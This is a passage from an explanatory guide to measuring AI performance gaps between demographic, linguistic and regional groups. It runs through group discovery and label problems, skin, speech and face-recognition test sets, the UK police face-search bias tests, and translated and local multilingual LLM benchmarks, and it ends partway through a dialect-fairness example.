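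Cluster A0 looks more informative because its members share something besides their scores. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors assess such patients themselves instead of relying on the model. But sensitivity among all patients with a BMI over 40 was 47%, the same as for everyone, so a very high BMI alone doesn't explain the misses. A hospital should first test men with a high BMI as a named group on new data. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a medical image model, they found gaps of similar size but different clusters, including one of older patients, so a single search gives only one of many possible lists of groups to test.

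Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose a stricter check for candidate groups in *Measurement Under Selection*. They split the test cases in two and use the first half to find properties whose error gaps are larger than random relabelling would usually produce. They report a property only if the second half shows a gap of at least ten points in the same direction.

In a test with a planted difficulty, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% of questions wrong when they needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% wrong when they did not. The check confirmed this gap, but it confirmed none of 48 candidate properties on samples from two public benchmarks. That is weak evidence that the model has no such gaps, because with samples this small the check would confirm a real 15-point gap less than 10% of the time.

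### When group labels are missing

Often nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States. Fewer than 4% of the devices came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% came with results by age group.

Alderman and colleagues recommend that people report their own attributes wherever possible. Some will decline or tick "other", and if the tester drops them, the results describe only those who gave a specific answer. Alderman and colleagues therefore want dataset makers to publish the share who do either. Official records can also be wrong, for example when they misstate the gender of someone who doesn't identify with the one assigned at birth.

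If self-reports are unavailable, testers sometimes ask annotators to guess each person's group, or they use a proxy, such as skin tone for race. Even guesses that are mostly right can hide much of the gap between groups. In the clinic's first test, the model found 76 of 80 cases among younger patients and 8 of 20 among older ones. If the ages had been missing and someone had guessed wrong for one in five patients in each age group, the "older" group would have contained 16 older patients with the disease and 16 younger ones.

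| Sensitivity | Younger | Older | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True age groups | 95% | 40% | 55 points |
| Guessed age groups | 92% | 68% | 24 points |

Errors in guessing people's groups distort the smaller group's results most, because many of the people assigned to it actually belong to the large group. This calculation assumes that those errors are unrelated to the model's errors. If the guesses and the model's outputs are based on the same photo, both may be wrong about the same faces, and the measured gap could be too large or too small.

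Barocas and colleagues also object on ethical grounds to guessing people's groups or using proxies for them, because both practices impose labels on people and can suggest that everyone in a group looks alike. Testers can avoid some of these problems by reporting results for the visible property itself, such as skin tone, but then they can't draw firm conclusions about race.

Researchers can measure and partly correct such errors using a small sample with true labels. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train models to infer attributes such as age band, sex and image quality from a medical image. They then use the labelled sample to adjust the inferred probabilities, and give less weight to attributes that the models infer poorly. When they used the inferred groups in five training methods on three datasets, worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 combinations. The inferred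 groups evidently contain useful information, but this experiment measured their value for training, not how accurately they can be used to estimate gaps between groups.

Each of these options carries a privacy risk. Alderman and colleagues warn that rare attributes can identify people, especially when someone links several datasets, and that in some countries a record of a person's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution. They recommend publishing only group totals when individual records would put people in danger. But no one can calculate results for older women from separate totals by sex and by age, so the dataset's holders would have to run the tests on combinations themselves.

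Inferring an attribute doesn't remove the risk, since it creates a sensitive record about someone who may have chosen not to disclose that attribute. Some laws also restrict collecting such data. Barocas and colleagues add that people may not want anyone to evaluate a system on their group, whatever the benefits. The clinic should therefore ask patients which groups to test and which attributes they are willing to have recorded.

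## Choosing and building test sets for images, speech and medicine

Once the clinic has chosen its groups, it needs test cases from each. A test set with many groups can still be useless for comparing them, for instance if one group has only a handful of cases or one group's photos are blurrier than another's.

### What a diverse test set needs

The size of a group matters less than the number of cases used to calculate its score. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who are ill. To estimate a sensitivity of about 50% to within 10 percentage points, the clinic needs roughly 100 ill patients from each group. If one patient in ten is ill, it needs to test about 1,000 patients per group. The clinic's first test included only 20 ill patients over 65, so its sensitivity estimate of 40% for that group could be off by more than 20 percentage points.

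The clinic can save work by picking 100 known cases and 100 known non-cases from each group to measure sensitivity and the false positive rate, which don't depend on the ratio of cases to non-cases. Accuracy and calibration do depend on that ratio, so the clinic would have to check them on an ordinary sample of patients.

Test data should be collected and processed under similar conditions for every group. If most of the older patients' blood samples went to a different laboratory, the clinic can't tell whether a gap in the model's performance comes from age or from the laboratory. Gender Shades had this problem with its African portraits, so it checked the South African ones separately.

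The labels must be about equally reliable in every group, because a model looks better than it is when the labels contain the same mistakes it makes. Suppose doctors had overlooked the disease in 8 of the 20 older patients who had it, and the model missed the same 8 and 4 others. The test would count only 12 older cases, of which the model found 8, so the measured sensitivity would be 67% instead of 40%.

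Consent is both an ethical and a practical requirement. People who agree to take part can report their own age, ancestry or gender, so nobody has to guess. If data is collected without consent, people may later demand its removal, after which the benchmark's old scores are no longer comparable with new ones.

The test set also shouldn't overlap with the training data. Developers should split data by person, because a model may recognise a patient from its training data even if the scan is new. A large model's training data may include any test set on the public web, so a clinic that buys a model is safest testing it on its own unpublished records.

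### Reweighting, combining or collecting

Reweighting is enough when a test set has plenty of cases from every group and only the proportions are wrong. The tester multiplies each group's score by that group's share of the use population and adds the results, as in the earlier comparison of the clinic's two models. But if group B makes up 20% of the clinic's cases and the benchmark has only five cases from B, each of those five moves the overall score by 4 points. With 50 cases from B, each would move it by 0.4 points.

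Combining test sets can fill a gap if the sets use the same definitions and similar equipment. But if all the older patients come from one hospital's dataset and all the younger ones from another's, combining them gives a larger test without a fair comparison of the age groups, because any difference in results could come from the hospitals instead. Ideally each source includes every group, and the tester compares groups within each source before pooling.

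The clinic should collect new data if no existing set includes a group, if the existing sets come from conditions very different from its own, or if the model has probably trained on them. This is the most expensive option, and the projects below show what it can achieve.

### Household objects by country and income

Dollar Street is a collection of photos of everyday things in homes, made to show how people live at different incomes. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) reports 38,479 images from 63 countries, from households with monthly incomes between about $27 and $19,671 after adjusting for local prices. Coverage is uneven, with 45 images from Canada and 4,704 from India.

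*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) used it to test six object-recognition systems on 117 kinds of object, and found that they did worse on items from poorer homes. Those systems are long out of date, but DINOv3, the 2025 image model described earlier, still did much worse on the poorest households than on the richest.

Some of this gap may come from the photos. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical images of the same object and noted differences such as pose, size or something blocking the view. The models' failures were most closely associated with dark lighting, blocked views and differences in texture. Whether failures on dark photos should count against a model depends on its use, and they should if people in poorly lit homes will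 be using it.

Dollar Street's labels create another difficulty. They describe what the household uses an object for, so a straw mat that someone sleeps on is labelled "bed". A model that answers "straw mat" gets no credit, even though it has recognised the object. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabels the collection with both the object's function and its ordinary name, so that testers can tell these labelling mismatches from failures to recognise the object.

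Country and income are also correlated. Suppose a model correctly identifies 60% of objects in poor homes and 80% in rich ones, wherever the homes are. If 80% of the photos from region A and 20% of those from region B show poor homes, the model scores 64% in A and 76% in B. Income accounts for the whole 12-point gap, though it could be mistaken for a regional difference. A tester can check for this by comparing homes with similar incomes in both regions, if the test set has enough of them.

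GeoDE contains about 62,000 images of 40 kinds of object, photographed for the dataset by people in six world regions. *GeoDE* (2023) reports choosing objects that were likely to look different in different places, such as stoves, and dropping animals that don't live in every region. The dataset may therefore overstate the regional gap for an average object. Even so, the CLIP model that Richards and colleagues tested had a much smaller regional gap on GeoDE than on Dollar Street. A likely reason is that GeoDE's photographers needed a phone and an internet connection, so the dataset probably includes fewer very poor homes.

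### Consented images of people

Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025. It has 10,318 images of nearly 2,000 people from more than 80 countries or areas. Alice Xiang leads the project, and AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) describes FHIBE as the first publicly available, consent-based and globally diverse set of human images for testing bias across many computer-vision tasks. These tasks include detecting faces and bodies, estimating poses and answering questions about images.

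The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes a benchmark that covers people, cameras and surroundings, including lighting and distance. Testers can therefore check whether a performance gap between two groups remains among photos with similar lighting. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) presents the project as an alternative to images scraped from the web without consent or payment. In one of Sony's tests, some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. The annotations pointed to the greater variety of their hairstyles as a factor, which gender labels alone would not have revealed.

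Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* states that the licence bars developers from training on FHIBE, except to build tools that reduce bias. If developers comply, this should help keep the test set separate from training data.

FHIBE's two thousand people come from 80 places, an average of 25 per place, so the dataset can support comparisons between broad groups but few between countries. People who volunteer and pose for a photo project may also differ from those a street camera films.

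### Skin disease on light and dark skin

Diverse Dermatology Images is a small test set built for one comparison, between AI performance on the lightest and darkest skin. Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, collected 656 images of 570 patients from Stanford's clinics. A laboratory had examined tissue from every lesion, so the labels did not depend on a doctor's judgment of the photo. The researchers matched patients with the lightest and darkest skin by type of diagnosis, age, sex and date of the photo.

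Three models for detecting skin cancer did much worse on these images than in their original tests, and worse on dark skin than on light skin. Dermatologists who judged the same photos also did worse on dark skin. Many skin datasets are labeled by doctors looking at photos, so their labels may be least reliable for the patients on whom the models do worst. Training the models further on some of the images closed their performance gap between light and dark skin.

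The scores come from models from 2022 or earlier, so only the test's design is useful for evaluating current ones. The images of the darkest skin include only 48 malignant lesions, so a sensitivity measured on them could be off by about 14 percentage points. Doctors also take tissue samples mainly from lesions they are unsure or worried about, so the test can't show how a model would do on the ordinary moles that people photograph at home.

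### Speech recognition

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested transcription systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken) averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

The researchers had to combine two collections to get both groups. The Black speakers came from a project with interviews in North Carolina, New York State and Washington, D.C., and the white speakers came from another project in California, so the groups also differed in region and in who recorded them. The researchers matched the two sets of recordings by the speaker's age and gender. They also compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers, and the gap was just as large. This rules out differences in vocabulary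 or grammar as the whole explanation and points to how the systems processed the sound, but it can't fully separate the effects of accent from those of recording conditions.

All five companies have had years to replace those systems, so the 2020 figures are weak evidence of the size of the gap today. The matched-phrase check is still worth copying. A tester could go further and have people from every group read the same text into the same microphone, though read speech is easier to transcribe than conversation.

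### Recognising speakers

Speaker recognition identifies who is talking, for example to let a customer into a bank account by phone. A false positive lets in a stranger, and a miss locks out the real customer. Hutiri and Ding (2022), in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, examined VoxCeleb, a popular benchmark made from YouTube clips of 1,251 celebrities. Researchers use three versions of it:

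| Test set | Speakers | How it pairs recordings | Women's share of speakers | Women's share of recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb 1 test | 40 | Only people whose names start with E | 38% | 29.5% |
| VoxCeleb 1-E | 1,251 | At random | 45% | 41.8% |
| VoxCeleb 1-H | 1,190 | Same gender and nationality | 44% | 41.1% |

Choosing people by the first letter of their names saves effort, but names correlate with language and ethnicity, and 40 speakers are too few for reliable results. Random pairing makes the test too easy, because many pairs consist of a man and a woman, or of people with quite different accents, and software can tell them apart without being good at recognising voices. The model did clearly worse on the 1-H set, whose pairs are more like members of a household sharing a smart speaker.

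On the 1-H set, error rates for American men were about average. For Indian women, the false positive rate was 13 times the average and the miss rate 1.3 times. Some groups are small, so individual ratios are rough, but nearly all the groups of women did worse than average. Hutiri and Ding tested two freely available models and no commercial products.

Part of the gap came from using one threshold for everyone. Hutiri and Ding combined both kinds of error into one score, and compared each group's score at the shared threshold with its score at the group's own best threshold. The shared threshold raised the error score by an average of 37% for women and 9% for men. This is aggregation bias in the decision rule, and a test that reported only the overall error would have hidden it.

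VoxCeleb also shows how one system's faults can bias a test set for another. Its automated collection process kept a clip only if face-recognition software confirmed that the right celebrity was speaking. People whose faces the software handled badly were therefore more likely to be left out of a test of voices. The dataset's nationality labels come from Wikipedia and serve as a proxy for accent, which is crude for a country like India, where people speak many languages.

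### Several kinds of shift at once

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of ten datasets for testing how well models perform when the data change. The changes are ones that happen in real use, such as a new hospital, a new wildlife camera or a later year. In the medical dataset, models learn to detect tumour tissue on slides from three hospitals, and the final test uses slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. With standard training, accuracy fell from about 93% on the training hospitals to about 70% on the new one.

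Another dataset tests whether a model can identify what a satellite image shows, such as a school or a farm. The test images are from later years than the training images, and the model is scored on the world region where it does worst. Average accuracy on the later images was about 53%, but accuracy in the worst region was only 32%. The score would have been higher if the test had only used later images or only scored the worst region.

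These are baseline scores from 2021, and better models have since overtaken them. The design is still useful because it keeps whole hospitals, cameras or years out of training, which random splitting does not. However, one unseen hospital is a sample of one. The clinic can learn from it that moving a model is risky, but not how large the drop would be at its own site. (Whether a fix that works at one hospital also works at the next is a separate problem.)

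### NIST's tests of face recognition

Face recognition has the longest record of official testing by demographic group. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that developers submit on government photos that it keeps private. In 2019, NIST reported that most of the algorithms tested performed differently across groups. The tests continue, and in June 2026 NIST's Patrick Grother reported in *Face Recognition* that false match rates still depended on demographic group for most submitted algorithms.

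Face recognition software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can miss a match between two photos of the same person or falsely match two different people, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that these errors usually have different causes. Misses depend heavily on photo quality, which suffers when photos of dark-skinned people are underexposed or cameras aren't adjusted for very tall or short people. False matches vary by group even when the photos are excellent, possibly because the training data held too few faces from some groups. Better cameras can therefore reduce a gap between groups in misses but can't be relied on to fix one in false matches.

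NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes the test of searches, in which software compares one photo with a whole database. NIST uses 858,000 visa-style photos to search a database of about 728,000 border-crossing photos of 350,000 people. The eight demographic groups are men and women born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. NIST has no ethnicity records, so it uses country of birth and picks countries with little recent migration from other continents. The results therefore don't directly cover groups such as Black Americans or people of mixed ancestry.

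An algorithm uses the same threshold for every search, because a real system usually can't adjust it to the person in the photo. In one of NIST's examples, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database produced a false match about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. In another, searches for West African women did so 19 times as often. NIST also cites results in which no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so buyers can avoid much of the problem by choosing an algorithm carefully.

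These ratios depend on who is in the database as well as on the software. In a simple example from Grother, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The software confuses two people from the first group once in 100,000 comparisons and two from the second once in 10 million, and never confuses people across groups.

- A search for an absent person from the first group gives about 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2 false matches.
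- A search for an absent person from the second group gives about 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008.

The software is 100 times worse for the first group per comparison but only 25 times worse per search, because each person in the second group could be confused with four times as many people.

The same arithmetic applies to NIST's figures. Its database has 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, so a ratio of 200 per search is roughly 60 per comparison. It has fewer than half as many West African women as East European women, so a ratio of 19 per search is roughly 50 per comparison. The two ratios differ about tenfold per search but are nearly equal per comparison. These conversions are approximate because some algorithms don't treat a search as a series of separate comparisons. NIST also warns that its search results don't carry over to other databases.

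### British tests of police face searches

British police use face recognition to compare a photo of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. They make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Cognitec, a German company, makes the software, and the government had Britain's measurement institute test it.

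For the test described in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory used photos of 401 people who had given consent, mostly actors and extras from agencies, plus some police cadets. It mixed these with about 180,000 custody photos, which had equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. When the person was in the database and the software returned its best match, the match was correct in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, which left too few errors to show a meaningful gap between groups.

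In that setting, the software returns somebody even if the person being searched for isn't in the database. To prevent this, a threshold discards weak matches. For each threshold, the table shows how often the software found the right person and how often it wrongly returned a match for someone who wasn't in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
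|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The size of the gap depends on the threshold and on how it is measured. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the difference in false positive rates between Black and white people from 5 percentage points to 39, while the ratio between the rates falls from more than 100 to about 4. At 0.90 there are no false positives, but a gap in misses appears, with the software finding 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

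A UK Parliament committee letter repeats a widely quoted figure from the campaign group Liberty, that at some settings a false positive is 100 times as likely for Asian faces as for white ones. This matches the row for 0.80. But the 0.04% rate for white faces probably reflects a single search, so one more false positive would have halved the ratio, and having none would have made it impossible to calculate. The gap is much larger than chance would explain, but the absolute rates are a more reliable measure of its size than the ratio.

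The precision of this estimate depends more on the number of people than on the number of photos. The 60 Black women in the test account for roughly 590 of the searches for an absent person. If those searches were independent, the standard error of the 9.9% rate would be about 1.2 percentage points. The laboratory reports 2.6, which is higher because software that mistakes a woman for someone else in one photo is likely to do so in her other photos too.

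The laboratory also reweighted its results to match the mix of people police arrest. Black women are 1% of those arrested, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would make up 9% of the people wrongly returned as the best match. White men are 69% of those arrested and would make up 29%. The laboratory notes that the mix of people searched for can affect who is wrongly returned more than the software's bias does. This kind of calculation requires a test set with enough people in every group.

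### The government's response

The Home Office published the results in December 2025. It said that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In this test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office acknowledged that the software was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", but said that trained staff check every match and that no one makes decisions on the software's output alone. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and said it had bought a new algorithm.

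Officials had known for over a year. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a minister said that ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation with the Guardian, reports that police chiefs raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The news site DESIblitz reported that the police lead for the database defended the reversal as the best way to protect the public. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data-protection regulator said it was disappointing that nobody had told the ICO about the bias earlier.

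In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed nearly all the false positives and lost only 1.6% of the correct matches. The loss in real searches is probably larger. The test photos were in focus and generally of good quality, although the lighting varied, whereas suspects' photos often come from security cameras or phones, and poor photos tend to get lower scores. Some database photos are poor too. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of Scottish custody images from 2019 to 2024 are unusable for such searches. Some of the leads that police forces missed would also have been false. The published test doesn't show how many were true and how many were false, which is a good reason to repeat it with realistic photos.

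The replacement algorithm comes from the French company Idemia. The Home Office says it is highly accurate at settings with no significant variation between groups. Cognitec's software also showed no significant gap in false positives at 0.85, so the algorithms should be compared on how many correct matches each finds at such a setting. With 60 Black women in the test, a difference of 1.2% against 0% wasn't significant, so a result of "no significant variation" is compatible with a gap that would affect many people over 300,000 searches a year.

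Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that police were using version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was available, and that Cognitec says later versions have much less bias. A test result applies only to one version at one threshold, so the test needs repeating after every upgrade. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) has since tested live face recognition by another company, Corsight, on the same set of people. Reusing the set makes results easier to compare, but groups it barely covers, such as people of mixed ethnicity, remain largely untested.

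None of these tests measures how well staff check the matches. Grother warns that people struggle to compare photos of unfamiliar faces, especially when they are tired, untrained or looking at a group they rarely see. Human checks have failed before. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition errors, as of March 2026. To find out whether checking removes the software's bias, testers would have to give staff real candidate lists and compare their mistakes by group.

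## Testing language models across languages, dialects and regions

A chatbot that answers well in English may do worse in Telugu, and one that writes fluent Spanish may still give someone in Bolivia the rules that apply in Spain. A clinic that bought a chatbot to answer patients' questions would have to test it by language, dialect and country as well as by age and sex. Questions that allow a fair comparison between languages are hard to find.

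### Translated tests and local tests

Testers can translate an existing test, usually from English, or collect questions that people wrote in each language. Translation gives every language the same questions, so a lower score in Telugu can't mean that the Telugu test covered harder topics. But the questions reflect the country they came from, so a chatbot could get full marks on a Telugu version of an American exam and fail an Indian exam.

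Locally written questions, such as those from school exams or driving tests, cover what people in a place need to know, but they differ from one language to the next. If a chatbot scores 80% on Telugu exams and 70% on Hausa exams, the Hausa exams may just have been harder.

Developers often translate MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam compiled from English sources. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2024) measured how often answering its questions correctly requires knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. The study had 200 annotators label 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. At least three people reviewed each question, and a label counted if half or more of them chose it.

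By this measure, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive, though the sample gave every subject equal weight, so the share in the full exam may differ. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Of those that required cultural knowledge, 86.5% were about Western culture, mostly that of the United States. In one subject, test-takers must make judgements by "moral standards in the US". The share of culturally sensitive questions was 68% in the humanities but only about 3% in science and mathematics, and none of the sampled questions on clinical knowledge were culturally sensitive. The clinic could therefore translate medical questions with less risk than history questions, though it would still have to check details such as drug names and emergency numbers.

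Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on each kind of question. On average, the ranking on culturally sensitive questions differed from the ranking on the whole sample by 5.7 rank changes, compared with 3.4 for the other questions. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the other questions make up 72% of the sample and a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall one. The culturally sensitive questions also come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, so some models may have changed rank because they are good or bad at those subjects.

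Global MMLU, the resulting test set, covers 42 languages and lets testers score the two kinds of question separately. Professional or volunteer translators worked on 25 of the languages, and 16 have only machine translations.

### Errors in translation

Translated questions are comparable only if the translations are sound. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) checked 12 benchmarks for Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, read a sample of questions from each benchmark and marked each one as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

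The machine-translated benchmarks contained many invalid questions. The three reviewers found no valid questions in a sample of 250 from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Fewer than 10% of the sampled MMLU questions were valid, though that sample had only 28. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two Icelandic versions of ARC, a set of American school science questions, but 55% of the sampled questions were valid in one and only 20% in the other. By contrast, the reviewers found no severely flawed questions in their sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted for Iceland.

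Some of the errors made questions impossible to answer properly. A question about Louis Pasteur's way of reducing bacteria in milk became one about "Louis Guðmundsson", probably because the model had replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones. In another benchmark, the right answer was the country Turkey, but the Icelandic text named the bird. That benchmark's developers had said they used only human translators. One ARC question consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times.

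The reviewers knew which benchmarks were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter, and they often disagreed on three of the benchmarks. They also didn't measure how the errors affected models' scores, and models can often answer clumsily worded questions. Newer models probably translate better. But an Icelandic speaker could have caught most of these errors by reading a small sample, so there is little reason to skip that check.

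Even a modest share of badly translated questions can make a model look worse in one language than in another when it isn't. Suppose a chatbot is equally good in English and Icelandic and gets 80% of sound questions right. If translation has ruined 10% of the Icelandic questions, the chatbot can only guess at those, and with four options it will get 25% of them right. Its Icelandic score will be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 25% = 74.5%, 5.5 percentage points lower than its English score.

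Translation quality also varies by language. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) used software to check translations of five benchmarks into 20 European languages. Of 10,042 HellaSwag questions, 327 had an empty answer option in at least one language. The software rated the German, Danish and Swedish translations highest and the Latvian ones lowest, so a model's low score in Latvian may be partly due to the translation. Such software also makes mistakes, and the researchers recommend using it to decide which questions people should check first.

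Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, tried to separate the two causes for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). They translated an English test into ten languages and attributed 55% of the resulting performance gap to the models themselves. Translation faults affected at least 6.4% of task-language combinations.

### INCLUDE-2.0

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches by collecting local questions and translating them into English. The benchmark has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, including 32 African languages, from 86 countries. The questions come from school and university exams, professional certificates and official tests such as those for driving licences. Native speakers checked that the text and answer options matched the original documents. About 78% of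 the questions had not appeared in public benchmarks, which lowers the risk that models had trained on them.

The researchers used GPT-5.5 to sort the questions into four kinds and translate each question. The table gives average accuracy for four commercial models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7.

| Kind of question | Example of a topic | Original language | English translation |
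|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere (region-agnostic) | A law of physics | 77.2% | 75.2% |
| Answer depends on the country (region-conditional) | The voting age | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| Widely documented fact about a region (region-anchored) | A major historical event | 83.8% | 81.7% |
| Locally embedded fact (region-embedded) | A traditional musical instrument | 69.3% | 60.8% |

In the original languages, the commercial models scored 14.5 points lower on locally embedded facts than on widely documented regional ones. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, had almost the same drop, at 14.4 points. Weak ability in those languages can't be the main reason, because the commercial models' drop was larger in English, at 20.9 points.

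The definition of a locally embedded fact partly explains the drop. Models learn largely from English text, and GPT-5.5 labelled a fact as locally embedded if it rated the fact's coverage in English reference sources as poor. The labels are also imperfect. Two people who labelled 100 of the questions agreed with each other on 76, and GPT-5.5's labels matched theirs 79.5% of the time on average. The result is therefore best read as a rough estimate of how much worse models do on locally embedded facts.

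### Weak language ability or missing knowledge

A model may answer a question in Hausa incorrectly because it misinterprets the Hausa or because it lacks the fact needed to answer. Asking the same question in English helps testers distinguish these two causes.

| | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in the original language** | The model has the fact and can use it in both languages | The fact is easier to recall in the original language, or the translation is faulty |
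| **Wrong in the original language** | The model has the fact but struggles with the language, or can recall the fact only in English | The model lacks the fact, or the question is faulty |

The lower left cell has two explanations, and the researchers used the region-agnostic questions to separate them. A model needs no local knowledge for a physics question, so if it gets one right in English and wrong in Hausa, the likely cause is its Hausa. They calculated:

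Δ = D(regional) − D(region-agnostic)

D is the share of questions answered correctly in English that the model gets wrong in the original language. "Regional" covers the three kinds of question other than region-agnostic. For Qwen 3-32B, an open-weight model, D was 32.7% for regional questions and 26.9% for region-agnostic ones, so Δ was 5.8 points, the largest among the 24 model versions tested. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from general difficulty with the language, and only a small part from regional facts that a model can recall only in English.

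Larger open-weight models were more accurate overall, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that size narrows the gap between English and other languages.

The four commercial models showed the reverse pattern, scoring 4.3 to 9.7 points higher on regional questions in the original language than in English. Models may retrieve a local fact more easily in the language of the training text that contained it. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models do better when a question's culture matches its language.

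But faulty translation could produce the same pattern, since nobody checked all the English versions. Language and linguistics is the benchmark's largest subject, with 28,000 questions, and a question about a language's grammar may make little sense in English. Three of the four commercial models also did worse in English on region-agnostic questions, where local knowledge should not matter. This suggests that translation accounts for some of their apparent advantage in the original languages.

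The researchers also looked for facts that almost all models lack. They marked a question as "knowledge-dark" if 23 models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. Of the questions on widely documented or locally embedded facts, 13.6% were knowledge-dark, but the share was 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria. Missing knowledge is probably not the only explanation. In both countries, about half of the knowledge-dark questions had scores significantly below the 25% expected from guessing. Models that merely lacked the fact would score about 25%, so a lower score suggests a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. GPT-5.5 may also have mistranslated questions from languages it handles badly, in which case models would fail in English because of the translation error.

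### Rankings by language and country

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy in the original languages, but another model outscored it in 36 of the 91 languages. The difference was statistically significant in only 8 of those. In Turkish, for example, GPT-5.5 outscored it by 94.8% to 94.3%, which makes no practical difference. In Oromo, a small model, Gemma 3-4B, outscored it by 27% to 23%, but both scores were close to chance, so neither model would be a sensible choice. In Maithili, Gemma 3-12B outscored it by 47% to 37%, a gap worth investigating when choosing a model for Maithili speakers.

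The order of the models was otherwise fairly stable. The median correlation between the overall ranking and the ranking in a single language was 0.95. A buyer can shortlist models by overall ranking and then compare them in the languages their users speak.

A score for a whole language can also hide differences between countries. INCLUDE-2.0 has Spanish questions from 20 countries. On average across the models tested, asking in Spanish instead of English helped more than usual with regional questions from Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than usual with those from Panama and Uruguay. A test using only questions from Spain would miss these differences, as well as models that answer a Bolivian patient's question using Spain's laws.

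The benchmark can't show whether a model is better in Turkish than in Oromo, because the two sets of questions differ in subject and difficulty. Romanou and colleagues warn users against such comparisons. All the questions are multiple choice, so a good score doesn't show that a model can explain a prescription in Oromo. Some questions cover disputed historical or religious matters and have an official answer, so a model loses marks for giving a minority view. All the commercial models tested now have successors, so current scores may be higher.

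### Dialects and users' backgrounds

Global MMLU's "dialect" label marks questions about regional English words and expressions. These questions test whether a model knows a dialect, not whether it treats people who write in that dialect fairly.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models treat people fairly regardless of dialect. The researchers gave models texts with the same meaning in African American English and Standard American English, without mentioning anyone's race, and asked for judgements about the writers. Because the meaning stays the same, a consistent difference in the judgements must come from the way the texts are written. The models were more likely to match writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and to convict them or sentence them to death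 in hypothetical trials. The models tested, up to GPT-4, are now old, but the method works for any model.

The clinic could test its chatbot the same way. It might take 200 messages describing symptoms, have speakers of a local dialect rewrite them, and count how often the chatbot advises an urgent visit for each version.

| | Dialect version: urgent | Dialect version: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard version: urgent** | 150 | 24 |
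| **Standard version: not urgent** | 6 | 20 |

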